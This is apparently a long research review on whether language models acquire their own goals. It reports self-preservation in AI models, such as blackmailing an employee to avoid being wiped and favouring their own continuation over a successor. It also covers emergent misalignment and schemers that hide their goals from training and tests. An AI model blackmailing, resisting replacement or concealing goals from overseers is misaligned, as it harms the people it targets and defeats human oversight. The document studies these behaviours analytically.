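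The claim that science fiction caused the blackmail is an interpretation of these results. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as tracing the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from such stories. They did not train a Claude model without science fiction to see whether the blackmail disappeared. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest to that experiment, but it was a small model answering multiple-choice questions. Training on stories of AI behaving well can reduce the blackmail even if stories of evil AI did not cause it. Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause.

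The reasoning that models wrote before resorting to blackmail suggests that they could also learn power-seeking from text about people. In one transcript, the AI's goal was to serve American interests. It reasoned that it could not do so after being wiped, and that the affair was its best leverage. Omohundro described this kind of instrumental reasoning, but here a character does it to serve a goal in the prompt. People in histories, thrillers and memoirs often reason this way about their careers, so a model could learn the pattern from a corpus with no robot stories. The written reasoning may not have caused the blackmail. If it did, the theorems about agents with goals are somewhat relevant to the character, even though they do not apply to the network's predictions in pretraining.

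The most obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI passed up a similar temptation, lowered misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over three tests. When the examples also discussed the AI's values and why it was declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users who faced the dilemma, worked just as well. One possible explanation, based on the character account, is that the model can learn more about who is speaking from a reason than from a bare refusal. Another is that the model simply learned more about ethics from the better examples. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain several of their results.

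According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. Silicon Canals points to a footnote saying that Sonnet 4.5's rate was below 1 per cent, not exactly zero, and that later models' pretraining text may have included descriptions of the test. A model trained on such descriptions might behave well because it recognises the scenario, so later models' zero rates are less informative than the experiments on Sonnet 4, which was pretrained before Anthropic published the scenario.

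### Do imitated preferences guide action?

Much of the early evidence came from questionnaires. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues. Larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. We would expect the first result if larger models are better at predicting what a character with goals would say. The second shows that post-training can strengthen such answers as well as suppress them, but neither result shows that a model would act to avoid shutdown.

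Developers have trained many models to deny any wish to survive, so asking them directly may now reveal little. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, instead tested 23 leading models for inconsistency, using 1,000 scenarios about a software upgrade. Each model judged the same facts twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. Most models decided according to their role rather than the merits of the case more than 40 per cent of the time. When facing replacement, a model would invent drawbacks of switching that it dismissed when it was the proposed successor.

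The bias weakened when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the same self, and grew when it described the two as competitors. This fits the idea of a character whose interests depend on the story. But all these models had been through post-training, so we can't tell from this result which stage of training produced the bias.

A model's choices between options may still be a poor guide to what it does at other times. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another, and worked out a ranking that correctly predicted about 94 per cent of its further choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, and told them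 that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the entry won. Other models compared pairs of entries without being shown the promised outcomes.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome high in the model's ranking | Outcome low in its ranking | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | No such urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
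| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, the models wrote no better than with nothing at stake, and letting them reason before writing essays made no difference. Yet the other rows show that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges could tell better writing from worse.

The simulator account would explain the pattern fairly well. World-class essayists write better essays than skilled ones, so the label changes the prediction, but little in the corpus links a translation's quality to which country's patients will receive the prize money. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings are not desires of the kind that would motivate an animal. That seems right for the effort a model puts into writing. However, they did not test whether a preference guides a choice between actions,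 and they mention work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. They also left out the newest leading models because of the cost.

Blackmailing Kyle is a choice of this second kind, because the scenario shows the model both the threat and a way to remove it. A preference that appears only in such scenarios can still cause harm in them, but it is less worrying than a constant preference for survival, which would also affect how a model translates a contract or writes a grant abstract when nobody has mentioned shutdown. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of preferences that affect unrelated tasks in this way, though survival was not among the outcomes they included.

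### Is a simulated villain any less dangerous?

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI with a will to survive say more about us than about language models. This matches janus's account of where the tales come from. But if a company lets a model send email, a story about blackmail can lead the model to send a real threat to an employee. The Next Web (2026) objects that the harm is the same whether an AI is evil or is only playing an evil AI. janus raised this point in 2022, citing an earlier essay which argued that a model's actions can be as deadly as an agent's even if the model doesn't care about their consequences.

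The objection is correct about the harm, which should matter to anyone deciding what a model may access. But finding the cause and choosing a remedy depend on whether the wish to survive belongs to the network or to a character it plays. A network that itself wanted to survive should pursue survival under any name and in any role, and better stories might only teach it to act nicer. If the wish belongs to a character, changing the name, the setting or the training stories should make a difference, and in Anthropic's experiments all three did. This supports the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because a network with its own aims could also respond to such changes.

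A remedy aimed at particular characters can fail because a new setting can call up a different one. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. If imitation explains any of these, the models are probably imitating people at work, so stories about robots that accept being switched off may not help much with an agent that is keeping a dishonest firm's accounts.

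## Can training instil traits the loss does not reward?

When a model blackmails someone the way a fictional computer might, that behaviour has a source in the training text. But training can also change how a model behaves in situations its data never cover, because each update alters weights that the model uses for many things.

### One step, two weights

Suppose a model predicts only whether a sentence ends with an exclamation mark, and has two weights, u and v. It multiplies u by a signal that is 1 in chatty writing and 0 elsewhere, and v by a signal that is 1 in recipes and 0 elsewhere. It adds the results to get a score, then turns the score into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−score). Both weights start at zero, so every sentence initially gets a probability of 50 per cent.

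The program now trains the model on a single chatty recipe that ends with an exclamation mark. The slope on the score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and because both signals are 1, the slope on each weight is also −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, both weights rise by 0.1.

| Sentence | Signals for u and v | Score after the step | Probability of "!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty recipe (the training example) | 1, 1 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
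| Chatty email | 1, 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Formal recipe | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Formal email | 0, 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

The training data contained no emails, so the loss neither rewarded nor penalised the change in how the model predicts them. For a small step, the change in the score on any other input is

change = −α × (slope on the trained score) × (g_trained · g_other)

Here g lists how much the score on an input would rise with each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For the chatty recipe and the chatty email this gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the change is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. If the product is negative, the other input's score moves the opposite way. If it is zero, the other input is unaffected, but few of these products will be exactly zero in a network with billions of weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives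 a version of this equation for networks where the trained output and the affected output are different.

### A taste for owls, learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that training can instil a trait the loss does not reward, an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they trained a student, another copy of the same underlying model, to predict the numbers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students of a neutral teacher. Students could pick up worse traits in the same way, and one proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

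In later experiments, Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) asked teacher models to continue a list such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and discarded any reply containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They trained each student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, using the ordinary next-token loss.

Such a filter can't remove the preference, because the preference affects which numbers the teacher picks. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that most of the transfer disappeared when training skipped the rare tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the frequencies of the numbers alone can transmit the preference. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's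 replies, then drew new numbers at random in those proportions. Training on the random numbers preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another family of open models.

### The theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer is to be expected when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any given input, let J be the table of slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J d. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

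Δ = α Jᵀ J d

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · Δ = α |J d|² ≥ 0

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. It points partly in the same direction unless acquiring the trait left the teacher's outputs on that input unchanged. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step on another loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, to a first approximation.

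In the model with two weights, suppose the teacher's u is 0.3 higher than the student's and v is the same. The teacher's score on a chatty recipe is then 0.3 higher. If the student takes a step towards that score with a learning rate of 0.1, both of its weights rise by 0.03. Its predictions for chatty emails have moved towards the teacher's, although it trained on a recipe. The student doesn't become a copy of the teacher, because its v has also moved and the teacher's never did. If the student had started from different weights, u might have carried some other signal, and raising it would have had nothing to do with chatty writing.

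The proof covers only a small training step close to the weights the student and teacher both started from. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a student trained for longer can fit the teacher's outputs by changing weights that don't affect the trait.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the process over many training steps in a much simpler system. Their small networks had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher to recognise digits also changed its spare outputs. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student recognised 55 per cent of digits without having trained on any, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

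At each step, the researchers compared the training gradient with the gradient that would have improved digit recognition. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (a cosine of 1 would mean that they pointed the same way), but the cosine was positive on 78 per cent of steps. A second version of the experiment removed the overlapping part from the update whenever the cosine was positive. Accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before, so the ability to recognise digits had not helped it meet its training objective.

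### Is it an accident of the method?

In language models, the internal change behind a trait may do more to lower the student's loss than the digit experiment suggests. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its hidden states. Students learned a closely aligned vector. Adding a model's own vector lowered its loss on the numbers it had written under the instruction, so gradient descent would tend to strengthen it. Students also came to prefer cats because the same vector affects answers about animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the animal's vector never made the model name that animal as its favourite, and the preference didn't transfer to students.

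Nief and colleagues think the whole effect is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments the effect faded when the add-on was too small or too large, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. Some students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of their answers when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training, but in 13 per cent without them. The figure before training was 9 per cent.

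The LessWrong reply *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* attributes the first result to the choice of learning rate and too few distinct examples. Tang and colleagues have since found transfer in a small base model when they trained all its weights. It is fairly clear that the effect doesn't require LoRA, and that modest changes to the set-up can make it disappear.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the shared start matters, using versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in the control group did.

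| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can occur without shared starting weights, but in this family most of it depends on them. In OLMo models, sharing the starting weights mattered less when the models were pretrained on different text. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text.

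### Flawed code and a bad character

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a related effect, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault produces broad misconduct. They paired each of 6,000 programming requests with code that contained a security flaw, then trained GPT-4o and other models to predict the flawed replies. The trained models wrote insecure code, and some also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

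Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user had asked for it for a security course. The second control is more informative because the flawed code was identical. In the original data, an assistant secretly adds a vulnerability to a trusting user's code, and a model that infers what kind of author it is predicting would treat that very differently from a teaching example.

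*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) repeated the experiment and extended it to eight more fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each and both correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers from any one field, but not after training on the correct ones. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. When people had written the training data, however, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model had become a little incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

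Rates of broad misalignment vary a good deal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured a rate of 27.7 per cent in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that such figures can change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

Claims about how easily the damage can be undone need similar care. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment completely with about 200 good examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports an almost immediate recovery, but then traces most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad replies. Once the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

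Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on bad answers to one kind of request about one subject, such as medical advice, and tested them on other subjects and kinds of request. Misalignment spread easily from medicine to finance or sport, but less easily from giving advice to summarising or criticising a text. A test made up only of requests for advice would therefore exaggerate how broad the misalignment is.

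### Why learn the broad lesson?

A model trained on flawed code changes more broadly, even though learning only to write flawed code would fit the data. The usual explanation is that a broad change fits the same data more efficiently.

Suppose the signals "this assistant means harm" and "this is a Python task" are active in the training examples, with strengths 2 and 1, and fitting the data requires some score to rise by 5. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its signal's strength, so the harm weight rises by 2 and the Python weight by 1, which raises the score by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This change has length √5, or about 2.2, whereas changing only the Python weight would require a change of length 5. In a conversation about money, where the harm signal is active at the same strength and the Python signal is off, the score is now higher by 4.

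Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared broad and narrow solutions in real models. (This is not the Turner who proved theorems about power-seeking.) They obtained a narrow solution by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. They compared the solutions on efficiency, which is how much a change of a given size lowers the training loss, and stability, which is how much of that gain remains after a slight disturbance to the weights. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach.

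They also looked for a narrow solution themselves, training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules in the hope that one would fit the advice equally well and do less damage elsewhere. None clearly did. Since nothing in the data penalised the broad solution, this is weak evidence about what a more varied training set would produce.

The broad change seems to draw on something the model had already learned in pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of internal directions in the original model that represent a kind of character. Removing them from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent without any fine-tuning. Removing them from the weight updates made almost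 no difference, so the network can apparently reach the same internal state through other weights. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature with a similar role in GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces such features to web documents about villains and domination, which fits the earlier evidence about imitated characters.

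Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour broadly when the model has no villain character to adopt. Askin and colleagues built artificial tasks with two acceptable answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence, and arbitrarily labelled one of them "misaligned". They pretrained a small network on these tasks from scratch and taught it always to give the "aligned" answer. They then trained it to give the other answer for one task and one subject. The change spread to other subjects and, less strongly, to other tasks, and it spread further from tasks the network had learned well. Shared computation is enough to make a lesson spread, and the characters available in a real model help determine what broader behaviour results.

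Some of the misconduct might instead come from losing earlier safety training. That can't be the main cause in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because a version of GPT-4o that was never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. But when Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the worst-rated caused more. Fine-tuning on almost anything may do a little damage of this kind.

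### Selected, carried along or drifting

Natural selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen. Haemoglobin also makes blood red, but the colour didn't need to be useful to evolve. Similarly, some traits of a trained model can reduce the training loss, while others can be by-products of the traits that do. An experimenter could in principle tell which kind a trait is by removing it and measuring the loss again.

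| Kind of trait | Why the model has it | Training loss without it | If training starts from other random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | It lowers the loss | Rises | Usually returns |
| Carried along | It shares weights with something that lowers the loss | Unchanged, if the useful part stays | Returns if the same weights again serve both purposes |
| Drifting | The random start and the noise of training left it there | Unchanged | May well be different |

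Kitkana and Arora's experiment is nearly a pure test of the second row, since they removed the student's ability to recognise digits without affecting the loss. In the owl experiments, training selected for predicting the teacher's numbers, and the preference for owls was carried along. Training on flawed code may select for the inference that the author means harm, because that inference makes the flawed replies more probable. Recommending a bank robbery was carried along with it.

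Drift requires that updates do not push the trait consistently in one direction. For example, a network's response to a string of symbols that never occurs in its data may simply result from its starting weights and thousands of unrelated updates. Even then, training may favour some outcomes over others. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses simple networks that compute the same function in different ways. When random noise disturbs the weights, some networks have a lower expected loss than others, and those with the lowest represent only what the task needs. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would gradually erase a trait that nothing maintains.

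Training could make a model power-seeking without ever selecting power-seeking as a means to a lower loss. This would depend on which weights and features power-seeking shares with the computation that lowers the loss, not on how many goals power serves. Vetter and colleagues' documents suggest that models do associate malice with domination. A model trained on bad code might then acquire a desire to dominate, much as another model acquired a fondness for owls.

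### What carries over to pretraining

Side effects through shared weights occur at every step of pretraining, because the equation for the model with two weights applies to any gradient step, but a varied corpus tests many of them. Suppose the chatty recipe comes in the same batch as a chatty email that ends with a full stop. The recipe pushes u up with a slope of −0.5, and the email pushes it down with a slope of +0.5. The two cancel and only v changes, so the model learns something only about recipes.

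Pretraining text contains insecure code alongside honest medical advice and sensible answers about money. A change that made the model write every author as malicious would raise the loss on most of that text. Fine-tuning can reach a low loss with this broad solution partly because the fine-tuning data contain no examples on which it fails. Wang and colleagues found that when they mixed correct answers with incorrect ones, the amount of misalignment depended on the proportion that were incorrect.

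The theorem about subliminal learning doesn't apply to ordinary pretraining. It assumes a teacher and student that have barely moved from the same weights, whereas a new model starts from random weights and reads text by millions of people and many other models. Tang and colleagues' results also suggest that a network has to learn a lot before hidden traits can pass to it. They repeated their experiment with copies saved during pretraining and found that number sequences transferred preferences only weakly between early copies, but much more strongly between later ones. The early teachers already had almost perfect preferences for their animals, so weak preferences in the teachers can't explain the difference. When students learned to match the teacher's full probabilities instead, transfer appeared in much earlier copies, but there was still almost none in those saved after 1,000 of the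 143,000 pretraining steps.

These students trained only on one teacher's output. None of these experiments measured what happens when such text is a small part of a web corpus, and the results for models with different starting weights suggest that the effect would be slight. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from a closely related model, since the two share most of their training.

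Pretraining also affects how widely a model generalises from later training. When Askin and colleagues put more "misaligned" answers into their small network's pretraining data, the effects of later training on one hard task spread more widely. A base model can therefore predict its corpus well and still contain associations that let later training on a few thousand bad examples have wider effects.

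A varied corpus doesn't test everything either. Ordinary web pages contain a lot about how people give medical advice but very little about what a network should do when it controls a company's email. In situations like that, traits the network picked up elsewhere can persist, and so could an aim of its own if it had one.

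## Could a pure predictor acquire its own goals?

Selecting for something need not create a wish for it. Evolution selected men for having children, yet most have no interest in donating to sperm banks. Similarly, a model trained to lower a loss that measures accuracy may not end up wanting accuracy, though the example from evolution doesn't tell us what happens in a language model.

### Does an accurate model want accuracy?

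Suppose we could let a model choose between predicting a difficult novel and predicting a page of zeros. A model that had the goal of a low loss would choose the zeros. A model that only computes good predictions would have no basis for choosing, and would predict whichever text it received. Training on a fixed corpus doesn't offer this choice, so the two models could make identical predictions and have the same loss.

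Researchers have had the same argument in reinforcement learning, over whether an agent trained with rewards will come to seek reward, as people often assume. The reward is only a number that the training program uses to calculate an update. Suppose a robot earns a point whenever it stacks a crate. The update strengthens the computations that led it to stack the crate, and these probably concerned crates and shelves. If nothing in the robot's network represented the points, the update had no computation about points to strengthen. Selecting for points also selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with them, such as a full shelf. On this view, the robot will probably end up pursuing full shelves rather than tampering with the counter to award itself points.

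The reply is that a higher score is still good evidence about what training will produce. Suppose the counter sometimes awards a point for a crate that only looks stacked. A robot that aims for points will then outscore one that aims to stack crates, and gradient descent will tend to favour it. Early networks contain no computation about points, but this isn't much of an obstacle, because training produces computation about the meanings of words even though early networks contain none of that either.

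This reply works where a model can score higher by pursuing the score than by doing the task. That can't happen in plain next-token prediction on fixed text, because a model gets the lowest expected loss by giving each token its true probability, and wanting a low loss can't improve on that. Training therefore doesn't select for this goal, though that alone doesn't prove that a trained model lacks it.

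### Goal agnosticism

In the forum post *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, the pseudonymous writer porby calls a system "goal agnostic" if it meets two conditions. First, it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, so any "values" we ascribe to it concern only which output it gives for which input. Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a capable agent that pursues a goal in the world and resists correction. By "negligible", porby means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash.

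An imaginary machine with a switch shows why the definition needs both conditions. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, because what it pursues depends on the switch, but one setting is catastrophic. A language model's prompt is like a switch with enormously many positions, and porby expects hardly any of them to produce such an agent.

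Prediction training arguably discourages a model from carrying preferences from one context into another. Suppose a model learns from games of both chess and antichess, in which players try to lose all their pieces, and that in a certain chess position players save their queen 95 per cent of the time. If the model's representation of what antichess players want affects its chess predictions and lowers the probability it gives to saving the queen to 75 per cent, its expected loss on the move rises from 0.20 to 0.34 nats. Gradient descent therefore confines each preference to the games where it improves predictions. Adding more kinds of author leaves fewer preferences that all of them share, and adding computer programs and instrument readings leaves almost none.

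This argument is convincing for preferences that affect predictions on ordinary text. porby accepts one exception, that a model trained only on people might keep a preference that all of them shared, but is not worried by it. The exception may deserve some worry, since nearly everybody wants to stay alive. But training should make even this preference conditional on context, because a model that expected every author to put survival first would make poor predictions about the writing of martyrs, who put something else first, and about weather reports, where the author's survival is irrelevant.

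The argument also depends on how much computation a network can do between input and output. porby imagines an extreme case in which a predictor contains a simulated world whose inhabitants spend years on a quest to find the next token's probabilities. Training could lower the loss without controlling what the inhabitants want, and one of them might work out what was going on. A transformer has a fixed number of layers between receiving a token and predicting the next, which leaves far less room for computation unrelated to prediction.

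A predictor's goal agnosticism does not extend to the characters it plays. A strong predictor will produce catastrophe, porby warns, if somebody prompts it to continue only catastrophic text or trains it on nothing else. A model that perfectly predicted one person in every situation would not be goal agnostic, because that person has preferences about the world and, with no other authors to predict, the model would express them whatever the prompt.

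Fine-tuning can weaken goal agnosticism too. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may build in values that the base model would have expressed only with a suitable prompt. porby suspected that the chatbots of 2023 had moved only slightly away from full goal agnosticism, but was more concerned about heavy reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards, because models with many different goals could earn them. Goal agnosticism also does not prevent misuse. porby put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30 per cent and attributed at least three-quarters of that to misuse.

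### Learned optimisers and schemers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes the opposing worry that a trained network may become a learned optimiser with a different objective from the one its developers used in training. A learned optimiser searches through possible plans or outputs and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A simple case would be a network that predicts a chess player's moves by searching for strong ones.

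An internal objective need not be a goal about the world. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. They think that if the system could compare enough plans, it would probably exploit the classifier's mistakes, for instance by having staff clean the operating theatre over and over and never operate. They consider this more likely than a drastic plan, such as blackmailing the administrators into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier learned from past cases what safe plans look like, and blackmail doesn't resemble them. The example shows that a search and an objective are not enough for dangerous scheming, but it is less reassuring about a search that judges plans by an accurate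 model of their consequences.

A schemer is a learned optimiser that behaves well in training to gain influence for another goal later. Suppose one model predicts text and has no goals, and another is a schemer that works out that it should predict as well as possible until it can pursue its goal. If both give the same probabilities on every passage in the corpus, their loss is the same and can't be used to tell them apart. A behavioural test also fails if the schemer recognises the test and responds as the model without goals would.

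### What would a schemer need?

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists three requirements for scheming. The model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must care about what happens after the current episode. It must also expect that performing well now will bring more power later, to itself or to other AIs. An episode here means the period over which training actually pushes the model to improve results, which may differ from what developers call an episode. In pretraining on fixed text, an output gets no credit for anything after its own token, so any goal about the effects of outputs extends beyond the episode.

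Such a goal might appear for unrelated reasons and survive, or training might create it because a model with the goal performs better. The second process is hard to start. Let h be how much a model cares about the distant future and s how well it understands its own training, with neither below zero. Suppose that small amounts of each change the loss by

ΔL = c h − b h s

where c is the cost of the distraction and b is the benefit of having a strategic reason to perform well. The slope with respect to h is c − b s. If s is zero, the slope is c, so gradient descent reduces h. If h is zero, the slope with respect to s is zero, so the prospect of scheming gives the model no push towards understanding its training. But a model might learn about training for some other reason, and once s exceeds c/b, caring about the future starts to pay.

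Carlsmith considers the need for small steps a serious objection, but he doesn't rule out that gradient descent could take them, and he notes that people have made similar arguments against the evolution of eyes. Another difficulty for a base model is that b is probably close to zero. A strategic reason to predict well would help only a model that had been predicting worse than it could, and gradient descent already strengthens accurate computation whether or not the model has a motive.

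Knowledge of training is easier to acquire. Carlsmith expects AIs that carry out real tasks online to have it by default. A base model has less use for it. Knowing how developers train language models helps it predict web pages on the subject, but recognising its own training run doesn't help it predict a recipe. Still, there may be clues to whether it is in training. Text sampled from a model at a low temperature is more predictable than real text, so a model might learn to tell the two apart. Bengio and colleagues also cite work by Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) in which language models recognised dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, when researchers applied it to the models' internal states.

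In the usual account, a schemer expects to benefit from performing well because training will then leave its goal unchanged. Carlsmith doubts that this would work reliably. Updates continue however well the model performs, and they could still alter its goal, especially if the same weights encode both the goal and the model's abilities. And if all schemers behave alike during training, whatever their goals, training doesn't favor any particular goal, so a schemer's goal may drift. A schemer wouldn't need to preserve its goal if later AIs were likely to have similar goals anyway or to cooperate with it, though Carlsmith finds several such stories more speculative.

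A schemer in pretraining would also have to wait through post-training, which developers use to change how models behave. But its outputs have no effect during pretraining, so it would give up no other way of pursuing its goal by predicting well. For a model that already met the other two requirements, even a small chance of success later might be enough.

Carlsmith's overall probability estimate of about 25 per cent was for a different kind of system, one that has had both pretraining and reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks. The estimate also assumes that the model is somewhat better than humans and that it already pursues goals and is aware of its situation, which are the two properties pretraining gives us the least reason to expect.

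### Which goals does training wear away?

Suppose a goal of strength g biases some of a model's predictions and raises the loss by ½ k g², where k measures how costly the bias is. The slope is k g, so each update changes the goal's strength to

new g = (1 − α k) × old g

If α k is 0.001, less than 0.005 per cent of the original strength remains after 10,000 updates. If the goal never affects a prediction on the training text, k is zero and g stays the same.

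Training therefore doesn't correct a goal that doesn't worsen the model's predictions, but the goal can still drift or fade as training changes the weights that encode it. It will last longest if those weights also help the model predict.

Whether a goal survives training also depends on when it develops. If it develops gradually in a model that can't yet recognise training, it will bias some predictions, and gradient descent will weaken it. To survive, it must either have no effect on training predictions from the start or arise in a model that can already recognise training and hide the goal during it.

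The most likely route porby can think of starts with a general search procedure that a large share of the model's predictions rely on. As the model improves, the procedure becomes able to represent the training process. Its target then changes from accurate prediction to something else, with accurate prediction as a means to the new target, and this happens too fast for gradient descent to reverse. porby doubts that prediction favours a search whose target is so easy to replace, that the target could change so fast, and that the new model could predict equally well despite having more to compute. The third doubt is the weakest, because the extra computation might be small. Carlsmith allows that its effect could be negligible compared with the other influences on training.

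A goal could also remain dormant until a model receives text unlike anything in its training data. On such text, porby expects the model to produce noise in some cases and behave like one agent or another in scattered others. These agents would have no reason to share a goal unless a single hidden optimiser was directing all of them, and we would again have to explain how that optimiser could have formed.

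### Are there more schemers than honest models?

If a schemer and an honest model get the same loss, something else must determine which one training finds. One suggestion is to count the possible models of each kind. An honest model needs a fairly specific goal to perform well, whereas many different long-term goals would give a schemer a reason to perform well. There are therefore more ways to be a successful schemer, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version, in which we give scheming substantial weight because a model could become a schemer in many ways, until somebody explains why training would avoid it.

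Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. A network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though about 10^430,096,561 different functions fit all the examples and almost none of them add accurately.

Training can also easily reach networks that fail to generalise. Goldstein and colleagues produced some by rewarding errors on held-out examples. These networks were almost perfect on their training data but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and still produced one that was right on 98.5 per cent of new examples.

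Belrose and Pope's parody defeats the argument if we count functions, but we could count settings of the weights instead. Suppose 20 on-off switches determine what a network does. If a simple rule requires 10 of them to be in particular positions, the other 10 are free, so 1,024 settings produce that rule. A complicated rule that fixes 18 switches leaves 2 free, so only 4 settings produce it. Counting settings therefore favours simple rules, which tend to generalise, so this version doesn't lead to a false prediction about addition. Hubinger defended a version of this kind in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay.

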